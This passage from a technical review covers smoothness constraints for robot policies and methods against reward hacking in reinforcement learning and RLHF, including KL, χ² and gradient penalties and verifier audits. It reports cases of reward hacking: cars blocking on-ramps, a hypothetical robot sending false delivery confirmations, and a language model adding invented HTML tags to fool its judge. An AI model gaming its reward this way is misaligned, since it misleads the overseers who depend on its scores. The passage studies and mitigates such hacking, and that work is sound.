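He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, connect sensitivity to stiffness, the torque with which a joint resists being pushed out of place. For one joint, their formula is approximately

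$$k=K_p\,(1-\alpha J)$$

K_p is the stiffness of the low-level controller, α scales the policy's output, and J is how much that output changes per radian of joint movement. With K_p = 100 and α = 0.25, a policy that ignores the joint's position gives a stiffness of 100. If J = 2, the target position moves in the same direction as the pushed joint, and the stiffness falls to 50. A softer robot may therefore need a policy that is more sensitive to joint position, but an ordinary Lipschitz penalty reduces this sensitivity and so only pulls the stiffness towards K_p.

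He and Nakamura penalise stiffness above a chosen maximum. In simulation, they hung a constant load of 40 newtons on a humanoid's hand and inferred its stiffness from how far it moved. With the maximum set to 1,000 newtons per metre, the stiffness was about 1,000. With the maximum set to 200, it was about 400, twice the limit. The designer could therefore adjust the hand's softness, but stiffness can exceed the maximum when only a penalty enforces it.

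Their walking tests also show why smooth commands and smooth motion need separate measurements. The jitter of the commands was 4.13 (in units of 10,000) without a Lipschitz penalty, 3.52 with the ordinary one, and between 3.03 and 3.19 with the stiffness penalty. The jitter of the joint speeds rose slightly with every penalty, although the results varied widely between simulated robots.

### The 2026 redesign of local smoothing

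A single bound for all states is awkward, because a walking robot may have to react sharply at one moment and gently at another. *L2C2* (2022) therefore proposed a local version. For each recorded step from s to s′, the method draws a point s̃ near s, at a distance in proportion to how far the state moved, and penalises

$$\rho=\frac{d(\pi(s),\pi(\tilde s))}{d(s,\tilde s)}$$

In practice this had little effect, and many engineers used a simplified form, (μ(s) − μ(s̃))², with a fixed weight. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, trace the failure to three details of the original code.

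The distance in the denominator depended on whichever part of the state had moved the most. When the state has 50 numbers, the largest of their random displacements averages 98% of the maximum possible. Nearly every sample therefore counted as distant and received close to the minimum weight. Kobayashi and Yamanaka raise the distance to a power that grows with the number of dimensions, which spreads the weights out again.

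The original measure of difference between two policies also could not exceed 1. It was flat when the policies hardly overlapped, so the penalty had no gradient where the policy was least smooth. The new version uses the KL divergence, estimated with the K3 formula, which often causes trouble in language-model training. Here the training code also differentiates through the sampled action, which supplies the part of the gradient that K3 otherwise lacks when used in the loss.

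Finally, the original took an ordinary average over the training batch, although a Lipschitz bound concerns the worst case. The new version combines the penalties x₁, …, x_N as

$$L=T\log\sum_i e^{x_i/T}$$

where T is their average. If four penalties are 1, 1, 1 and 5, the largest receives 71% of the weight in the gradient, compared with 25% in an ordinary average.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested the result on three simulated tasks and two learning algorithms, with 20 random seeds per combination. It made the actions smoother in all six combinations and raised the return in five. Removing any one of the three changes clearly weakened it. The LCP penalty did not reliably smooth the actions, and in one case the policy jittered when the sensors were noisy. They attribute this to the tiny neighbourhood the penalty covers. A policy shaped like a staircase has zero slope almost everywhere, so a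 penalty on the slope at sampled points can miss the jumps. However, they had chosen the LCP weight on only one of the three tasks.

A stronger penalty still reduces performance when the task rewards speed. A simulated four-legged runner moved more smoothly but more slowly as Kobayashi and Yamanaka raised the weight. On a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, the new penalty lowered joint speeds, torques and energy use over ten trials, with no significant change in how well the robot followed speed commands. In a harder demonstration with sudden sideways commands, the robot stayed upright with the penalty but fell without it.

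They kept the usual smoothness penalties in the reward throughout the Go2 training and used the new penalty alongside them. The project page for LCP (2025) presents the gradient penalty as a replacement for smoothing rewards, but in *DAMP*, Shen, Cui and colleagues (2026) also combine methods. They train a humanoid with both the gradient penalty and a reward penalty, weighted at 0.01, on the squared second difference of the actions. They didn't test either one alone.

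### Limits in physical units

An explicit limit lets the engineer write down the quantity that matters, such as a joint speed of at most 10 radians per second. Multipliers can enforce such limits, but Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out that this usually requires a separate value estimate for each limit and can make training unstable. They use a simpler method called Constraints as Terminations (CaT), which reduces all current and later rewards whenever the robot breaks a limit:

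$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,r_t\prod_{k\le t}(1-\delta_k)\right],\qquad \delta=\max_i\;p_i^{max}\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\text{excess over limit }i}{\text{largest recent excess}}\right)$$

With p^max = 0.25, an excess half as large as the largest recent one gives δ = 0.125, so the robot loses an eighth of its remaining return. If that return is 40, the robot loses 5, and it does best to break the limit whenever that gains it more than 5. Unlike a fixed penalty weight, this loss scales with the task reward, so multiplying every reward by ten leaves the trade-off unchanged. Because the robot can still gain by breaking such soft limits, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues describe them as strong preferences, not guarantees. For hard limits, they set p^max to 1 and treat any violation as the end of all later reward.

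Researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to reach targets under lunar gravity, then measured what fraction of the time it broke each limit in 5,000 ten-second episodes.

| Soft limit | With all limits | Without soft limits |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.92% |
| Leg position | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Body speed | 11.58% | 22.66% |

The robot with all limits never broke a hard limit, such as the ban on falling over. The body-speed limit was 0.25 metres per second and the farthest targets were 2.5 metres away, so a robot that stayed within the limit would have needed the whole episode to reach them. The robot often went faster. These percentages measure how long each violation lasted, but not how large it was.

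CaT can also interfere with penalties in the reward. Suppose a robot receives 0.2 for its task and loses 0.5 for using power, for a total of −0.3. If it breaks a limit and δ is 0.25, the total shrinks to −0.225, so the violation has increased its reward. At δ = 1, the penalty disappears entirely. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues avoid this by rewarding low power use with a positive term, e^(−power/μ), so that a violation can only reduce the robot's reward.

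### The September 2026 humanoid comparison

*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) applies limits of this kind to a humanoid. A walking robot needs quick legs but steady arms, especially when it carries something, so the paper's method, DeCap, sets tighter limits on the arms than on the legs and waist. The arms may accelerate at up to 20 radians per second squared, and the legs and waist at up to 600. The corresponding limits are 4 and 20 newton-metres for torque, 1.5 and 10 radians per second for joint speed, and 5 and 20 radians per second for the rate of change of the commands. The reward contains no smoothness penalty.

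DeCap also starts to reduce rewards before the robot reaches a limit. If q is the measured quantity and ε its limit, then between 70% and 100% of the limit

$$\delta=p^{max}\left[1-(1-u)^2\right],\qquad u=\frac{q/\epsilon-0.7}{0.3}$$

An arm joint turning at 1.2 radians per second is at 80% of its limit, so with p^max = 0.5 for the arms, δ is about 0.28. Beyond the limit, δ rises from p^max towards 1.

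Panchal and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds and tested it on flat ground in simulation. The table gives average command changes in radians per second and joint accelerations in radians per second squared. Lower values mean smoother motion.

| Method | Upper body: command change | Upper body: acceleration | Lower body: command change | Lower body: acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
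| Reward charge on first difference | 4.57 | 19.36 | 11.99 | 44.61 |
| Reward charge on first and second differences | 1.72 | 7.32 | 5.92 | 16.82 |
| LCP | 1.76 | 8.42 | 8.75 | 31.96 |
| CaT | 1.63 | 7.19 | 6.70 | 25.80 |
| Logarithmic barrier | 1.57 | 7.87 | 9.06 | 35.35 |
| DeCap without early reduction | 0.83 | 4.00 | 5.99 | 17.13 |
| DeCap | 0.65 | 3.80 | 5.02 | 14.13 |

For the upper body, DeCap reduced both measures by roughly half or more compared with every other method. But the CaT version used the loose leg limits for the arms as well, which allowed them 30 times as much acceleration. The reward penalties also treated arms and legs alike. Much of DeCap's advantage may therefore come from requiring steadier arms. A reward penalty with a higher weight for the arms would have tested this, but Panchal and colleagues didn't include one.

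For the lower body, the stronger reward penalty did better than LCP, CaT and the logarithmic barrier, and about as well as DeCap without early reduction. The full DeCap method did about 15% better than the stronger penalty. The two used nearly the same amount of energy, and both missed the commanded walking speed by an average of 0.30 metres per second. The robot with the stronger penalty also stayed within DeCap's limits on command changes more than 99% of the time, although its reward didn't include those limits.

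Panchal and colleagues group LCP with the constraint-based methods because it limits the policy implicitly. In the form that Chen and colleagues proposed, LCP is a penalty with a fixed weight, so its results are weak evidence of how well constraints work. DeCap's developers also made the comparison and adapted the competing methods themselves. They report trying several settings for DeCap but not for the others. The settings affected DeCap's results, since training collapsed and violations became far more common when the reduction began at 50% of each limit instead of 70%.

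They then ran three of the policies on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, with three walks for each. LCP was not among them.

| Method | Upper body: command change | Upper body: acceleration | Lower body: command change | Lower body: acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaT | 0.27 | 3.77 | 1.10 | 11.20 |
| Reward charge on first and second differences | 0.25 | 3.82 | 1.04 | 11.37 |
| DeCap | 0.10 | 1.75 | 1.03 | 10.72 |

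The arms were again more than twice as steady by both measures. In the legs, the smoothness measures hardly differed, but energy use was 27% lower than with the penalty in the reward. Sensors on the robot's head, torso and wrist recorded less rotation with DeCap on all five surfaces tested. The reductions were clearest on carpet and grass, while on gravel and slopes many of the differences were small compared with the variation in the measurements.

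With a 1.2-kilogram weight on its right hand, the robot completed every run unaided with DeCap, but an operator had to step in to keep it stable under a competing policy. Panchal and colleagues chose the limits by hand after measuring an ordinary walking policy, and expect that a robot with different motors may need new ones.

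## What penalties do when the reward is wrong

A smoothness limit can steady a robot's arms, but it can't correct a reward that misdescribes the task. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The designer wants short journeys for everyone and uses average speed as the proxy reward, since faster traffic normally means shorter journeys. After training, the self-driving cars block the on-ramps. Traffic already on the highway speeds up and raises the average, while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

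This is reward hacking, in which a learner scores well on the proxy reward but does worse at what the designer wanted. Padding answers to collect a length bonus is a mild case. Laidlaw and colleagues define the term relative to a reference policy, here ordinary human driving. They count a proxy as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

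### A proxy that is reliable near the reference

Suppose the delivery robot's reward depends on delivery confirmations, and the robot can send one without delivering anything. A false confirmation earns a proxy reward of 1.2 because it is quick, but its true reward is zero. The proxy correctly gives 1.0 for the short route and 0.8 for the quiet route. The reference policy takes the short route 20% of the time, sends a false confirmation 0.1% of the time, and otherwise takes the quiet route. Under this policy, the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of about 0.9. The table shows the exact optimum with a KL penalty.

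| Penalty weight β | False confirmations | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0.840 | 0.839 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.855 | 0.853 |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.936 | 0.908 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 1.030 | 0.786 |
| 0.02 | 99% | 1.198 | 0.009 |

A chatbot's proxy reward usually comes from a model trained on people's choices between answers that the initial model wrote. The reward model is most accurate on answers of that kind, and a KL penalty keeps the learner close to them by penalising movement away from the initial model. For the robot, a penalty weight β of 0.1 gives the highest true reward in the table, with few false confirmations. But the proxy reward keeps rising as β falls, so a designer who watches only the proxy can't tell when the true reward has started to drop.

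### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it, fitted smaller proxy reward models to most of these, and trained language models on the proxies. The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, which they call over-optimisation.

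With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and a and b for constants fitted to the data, the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The gold score peaks where its derivative is zero, at log d = a/b − 1. The gain falls back to zero at log d = a/b, where the KL divergence is e² ≈ 7.4 times its value at the peak. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Larger language models gained less from training but over-optimised about as much.

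Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. At a given distance from the initial model, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not change the gold score. The penalty thus had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings, and they ran all their other reinforcement learning experiments without the penalty.

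*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the gold score depends on the number of comparisons. It also cites later work that found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

### Rare answers with enormous rewards

A KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy contains rare but enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if F̄(x), the probability of exceeding x, falls more slowly than any exponential, so that e^{sx}F̄(x) grows without limit for every s > 0. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy rewards of the reference policy's answers are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy has both an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and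 an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

The proof constructs such a policy. Set the average proxy reward of the reference to zero and choose a high threshold t. Then raise the total probability of answers that score above t to c/t, without changing the relative probabilities on either side of the threshold. These answers add at least (c/t) × t = c to the average, however high the threshold is. The main part of the KL divergence is

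$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}$$

With c = 1 and a heavy tail of F̄(t) = 1/t³, the divergence is about 0.013 at t = 1,000 and 0.00003 at t = 1,000,000. With an exponential tail, F̄(t) = e^{−t}, it stays close to 1. When the tail is heavy, the learner can therefore gain a fixed amount of proxy reward with almost no penalty. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small divergence can barely change its average, and the learner ends up no better than the reference.

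The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. The result for light-tailed errors is more hopeful. If the error is independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward of the penalised optimum grows without limit as β falls to zero.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for ordinary answers from a chat model looked roughly normal, and only one test, on random text, was ambiguous. They also searched for text with an extreme score, but using the best result in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13. Real reward models therefore seem to be light-tailed, yet Gao and colleagues still observed over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this is because the errors are not independent of quality. In the robot example,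 the proxy is bounded, so it can't have a heavy tail, but its one large error is on the worst action.

### What staying close can't repair

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that a penalty of this kind only limits how far the learner optimises the same faulty proxy. It can also suppress real improvements. In the robot example, a false confirmation earns 1.2 whatever the value of β. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts false confirmations from 2.3% to 0.2%, but it also cuts the short route's share of deliveries from 63% to 27%.

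Another approach is to change the reward during training. The method allows for a total error of up to δ in the proxy rewards for a prompt, and minimises the worst-case regret, which is the gap between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same altered rewards. This adds a bonus for answers that have a high proxy reward but a low probability under the current policy. In experiments, the highest gold reward during training was 1.43 with this method, 1.27 with GRPO and 1.20 with PPO. A method that guards against the worst-case reward instead of the worst-case regret reached 0.79.

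This method hedges against errors but doesn't locate them either. For the robot with δ = 1, the formula gives false confirmations 53% of the time, because the proxy still ranks them first and the method has no reference policy to limit them.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no method can do much better without further information. They study rewards from a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects each answer and may accept wrong ones. Suppose it accepts two kinds of answer, A and B, and only A is correct. The training records would be identical if only B were correct. An update that makes B rarer without making A rarer is what the designer wants in the first case, but the opposite of what the designer wants in the second. A method that uses only the policy and the verifier's verdicts, such as a KL penalty, therefore cannot guarantee fewer accepted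 errors without losing correct answers. The robot's penalty, for example, would hold back a new and better delivery method worth 1.2 just as strongly as it holds back false confirmations.

The proof doesn't rule out success on a particular task, where the reference may happen to favour correct answers. To get a guarantee, Moya and colleagues use audits, in which someone checks whether an accepted answer is correct. They use the audits to estimate which parameter change would make accepted errors less likely, remove the part that would alter the overall acceptance rate, and add the rest to the update. This moves probability from accepted errors to correct answers.

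A test of this used a small language model that had to replace digits according to rules, and a verifier that checked only the last two digits. After GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% of all its answers were correct. With audits of every accepted answer, 97.2% of answers were correct, and with audits of a quarter of them, 95.2% were. The task made cheating easy because each prompt included a wrong answer that would pass.

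### Penalising the states a learner visits

Laidlaw and colleagues also keep the policy close to a reference, but they compare the states visited rather than the action probabilities. In one of their simulations, a policy gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained policy gives only slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, but over time these small differences push the patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on action probabilities stays small when this happens, while a penalty on the states visited rises.

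Their method compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, with later steps discounted. For these frequencies, μ(s, a), it uses the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{ref}(s,a))^2}{\mu_{ref}(s,a)}$$

The χ² divergence penalises increases in rare behaviour much more heavily than the KL divergence does. If false confirmations rise from 0.1% to 20%, they contribute about 1.1 to the KL divergence and about 40 to the χ² divergence.

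The divergence gives a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and measure both rewards in standard deviations under that policy. Then

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

This is because the standardised proxy equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error. Under the reference policy, the error has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can shift that average by at most √χ². Any proxy gain beyond √((1 − r²)χ²) must therefore come from the true reward.

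For the robot at β = 0.1, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.057, and the actual gain is 0.069. At β = 0.05, it doesn't guarantee a gain, and the true reward falls. To use the guarantee, a designer has to estimate r without full access to the true reward.

In practice, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the learner's states and actions from those of the reference policy. Its output estimates how much more often the learner visits each one than the reference policy does. They subtract a penalty based on this estimate from the proxy reward, update the policy with PPO and then retrain the second network. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with figures for traffic and glucose in thousands.

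| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes (grid) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

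Both penalties prevented the disasters that occurred without a penalty. In the glucose task, only the penalty on states allowed a real improvement over the reference. In the pandemic task, that penalty recovered only a small part of what training on the true reward achieved. These results use the best weight for each penalty. A designer who can't measure the true reward would struggle to find that weight.

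For a chatbot that gives one reply to one prompt, the prompt is the only state and the reply is the only action, so penalising states is equivalent to penalising actions. The choice between χ² and KL can still matter, but it made little difference in Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment (16.94 against 16.81, with a standard deviation of 0.27 for KL). They expect the distinction between states and actions to matter more for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

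Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train instead against the worst reward that still has correlation r with the proxy. Their objective looks similar but subtracts the square of the standardised proxy gain from χ², so the penalty is smaller for a departure that the proxy itself explains. Their policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, as one would expect from training for the worst case, but their average returns were also higher over a wide range of correlations.

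### Looking for flat regions

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, don't penalise distance at all. They penalise the size of the policy gradient, which measures how steeply the average proxy reward J changes with the model's parameters φ:

$$J(\phi)-\gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

Here γ is the penalty weight, not the discount factor. The training code computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it, computes the gradient again on the same answers, and uses the difference between the two gradients to correct the update. In one set-up this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

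The argument for the method has three steps. First, a gradient penalty favours flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters hardly reduce the reward. Second, similar actions seldom have very different proxy rewards at a flat maximum. Third, if the true reward never changes abruptly between similar actions, any abrupt change in the proxy is an error, so a policy that avoids such changes avoids those errors.

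The last step has a formula. Suppose the true rewards of two similar actions differ by at most D, while their proxy rewards differ by more than K, with K > D. If the policy produces such pairs with probability P, the reward model's average loss in predicting preferences exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

$$2\,(\sigma(K)-\sigma(D))^2\,P$$

where σ is the logistic function. With K = 2, D = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.013.

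The second step assumes continuous actions, a Gaussian policy with fixed randomness and a smooth proxy, none of which describes a language model choosing words. The assumption about the true reward is also doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make an answer wrong. Flatness rules out only one kind of error. A robot that nearly always confirms falsely is at a flat maximum, because under the usual softmax formula the gradient almost vanishes when one action has nearly all the probability. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty could favour flat but wrong maxima, though they did not observe this. Moya and colleagues say their impossibility result also covers gradient penalties, since these use no information about correctness. They see no contradiction, because Ackermann and colleagues make extra assumptions and report results on particular tasks.

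### Gradient penalties and reference resets

Ackermann and colleagues first tested the idea indirectly through reference resets, in which the current policy periodically replaces the reference. If every round converges, i rounds are equivalent to one round with a penalty weight of β/i. However, neither a lower fixed weight nor a weight that fell in the same proportion matched the resets. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the course of training. After each reset, the gradient grew and then shrank, and the reward model became more accurate on the learner's answers as the gradient shrank. Resets work only if training continues well after the reward has levelled off, so they require many more steps.

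The table gives the percentage of answers that a judge preferred to a reference answer. The same judge labelled the training comparisons. It was a large reward model for summaries and GPT-4.1 Nano for instructions.

| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | – | 62.2 | 78.1 | – |
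| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | – | 68.5 | 76.4 | – |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | – | 54.1 | 70.2 | – |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | – | 82.5 | 82.0 | – |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |

On instructions, the gradient penalty did best at every model size, but it led the next-best method by under 2 points for the two smaller models. The whole process was repeated three times for the 1.5B model, each time with a new reward model. The gradient penalty was well ahead when the reward model was weak, but resets did slightly better with the most accurate one. This fits the explanation, since avoiding errors helps less when there are fewer of them.

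The differences were larger in mathematics. Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, once with a program checking the answers and once with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as judge. Both versions also rewarded correct formatting. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

| Reward and model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
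| Program, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to raise the judge's scores by adding brackets and invented HTML tags, while its real accuracy fell. The gradient grew as the hacking began, so a designer could treat a growing gradient as a warning sign, though it isn't reliable if the proxy has flat errors.

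Even when a program did the checking, the model trained without a penalty focused too much on the easy formatting reward. On the harder MATH problems, the 1.5B model reached 57.6% with the gradient penalty and 54.8% without a penalty. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the hardest group of questions rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with the penalty and fell from 15.2% to 14.3% without it.

The comparison between the gradient penalty and KL is less fair in mathematics than on instructions. Ackermann and colleagues tried two learning rates for the gradient penalty and for no penalty, but apparently not for KL, and they did not tune the weight of either penalty. They also put the KL penalty in the loss, and in experiments by Shah and colleagues it did worse there than in the reward. A well-tuned KL penalty might therefore close some of the gap, but the gap is large with the judge, where the gradient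 penalty led by 12 to 17 points.

### Why some developers omit the KL penalty

Many developers now train reasoning models without a KL penalty when a program checks the answers. *DAPO* (2025) gives the usual reason: a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning, so a penalty on distance is unnecessary. *DAPO* uses a rule-based reward to avoid the hacking that reward models are prone to. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, omits the penalty to allow freer updates and reports no over-optimisation or instability as a result. According to Ackermann and colleagues, GLM-4.5 was also trained without the penalty, while Kimi K2 was trained with it for stability.

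*Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty because the learner and the reference model together didn't fit in the memory of its two graphics processors. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) compared runs with and without the penalty and found no noticeable effect on training.

The GSM8K results support treating rewards from a program differently from rewards from a language model. With a program as checker, the KL penalty reduced the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With a language model as judge, the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9% without a penalty. But a rule-based reward can also be flawed, as with the verifier that checked two digits, so the fact that a reward is "verifiable" is not a sufficient reason to drop the penalty.

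A KL penalty may also have a purpose unrelated to errors in the reward. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without one in tasks that gave a reward only at the end. The penalty kept the policy from moving too far from the recent version of the model that had written the training answers during repeated updates on those answers. Before removing a KL penalty, a developer should therefore check which model it uses as the reference. A reliable reward makes a penalty towards the initial model less necessary, but updates still need to be stable.
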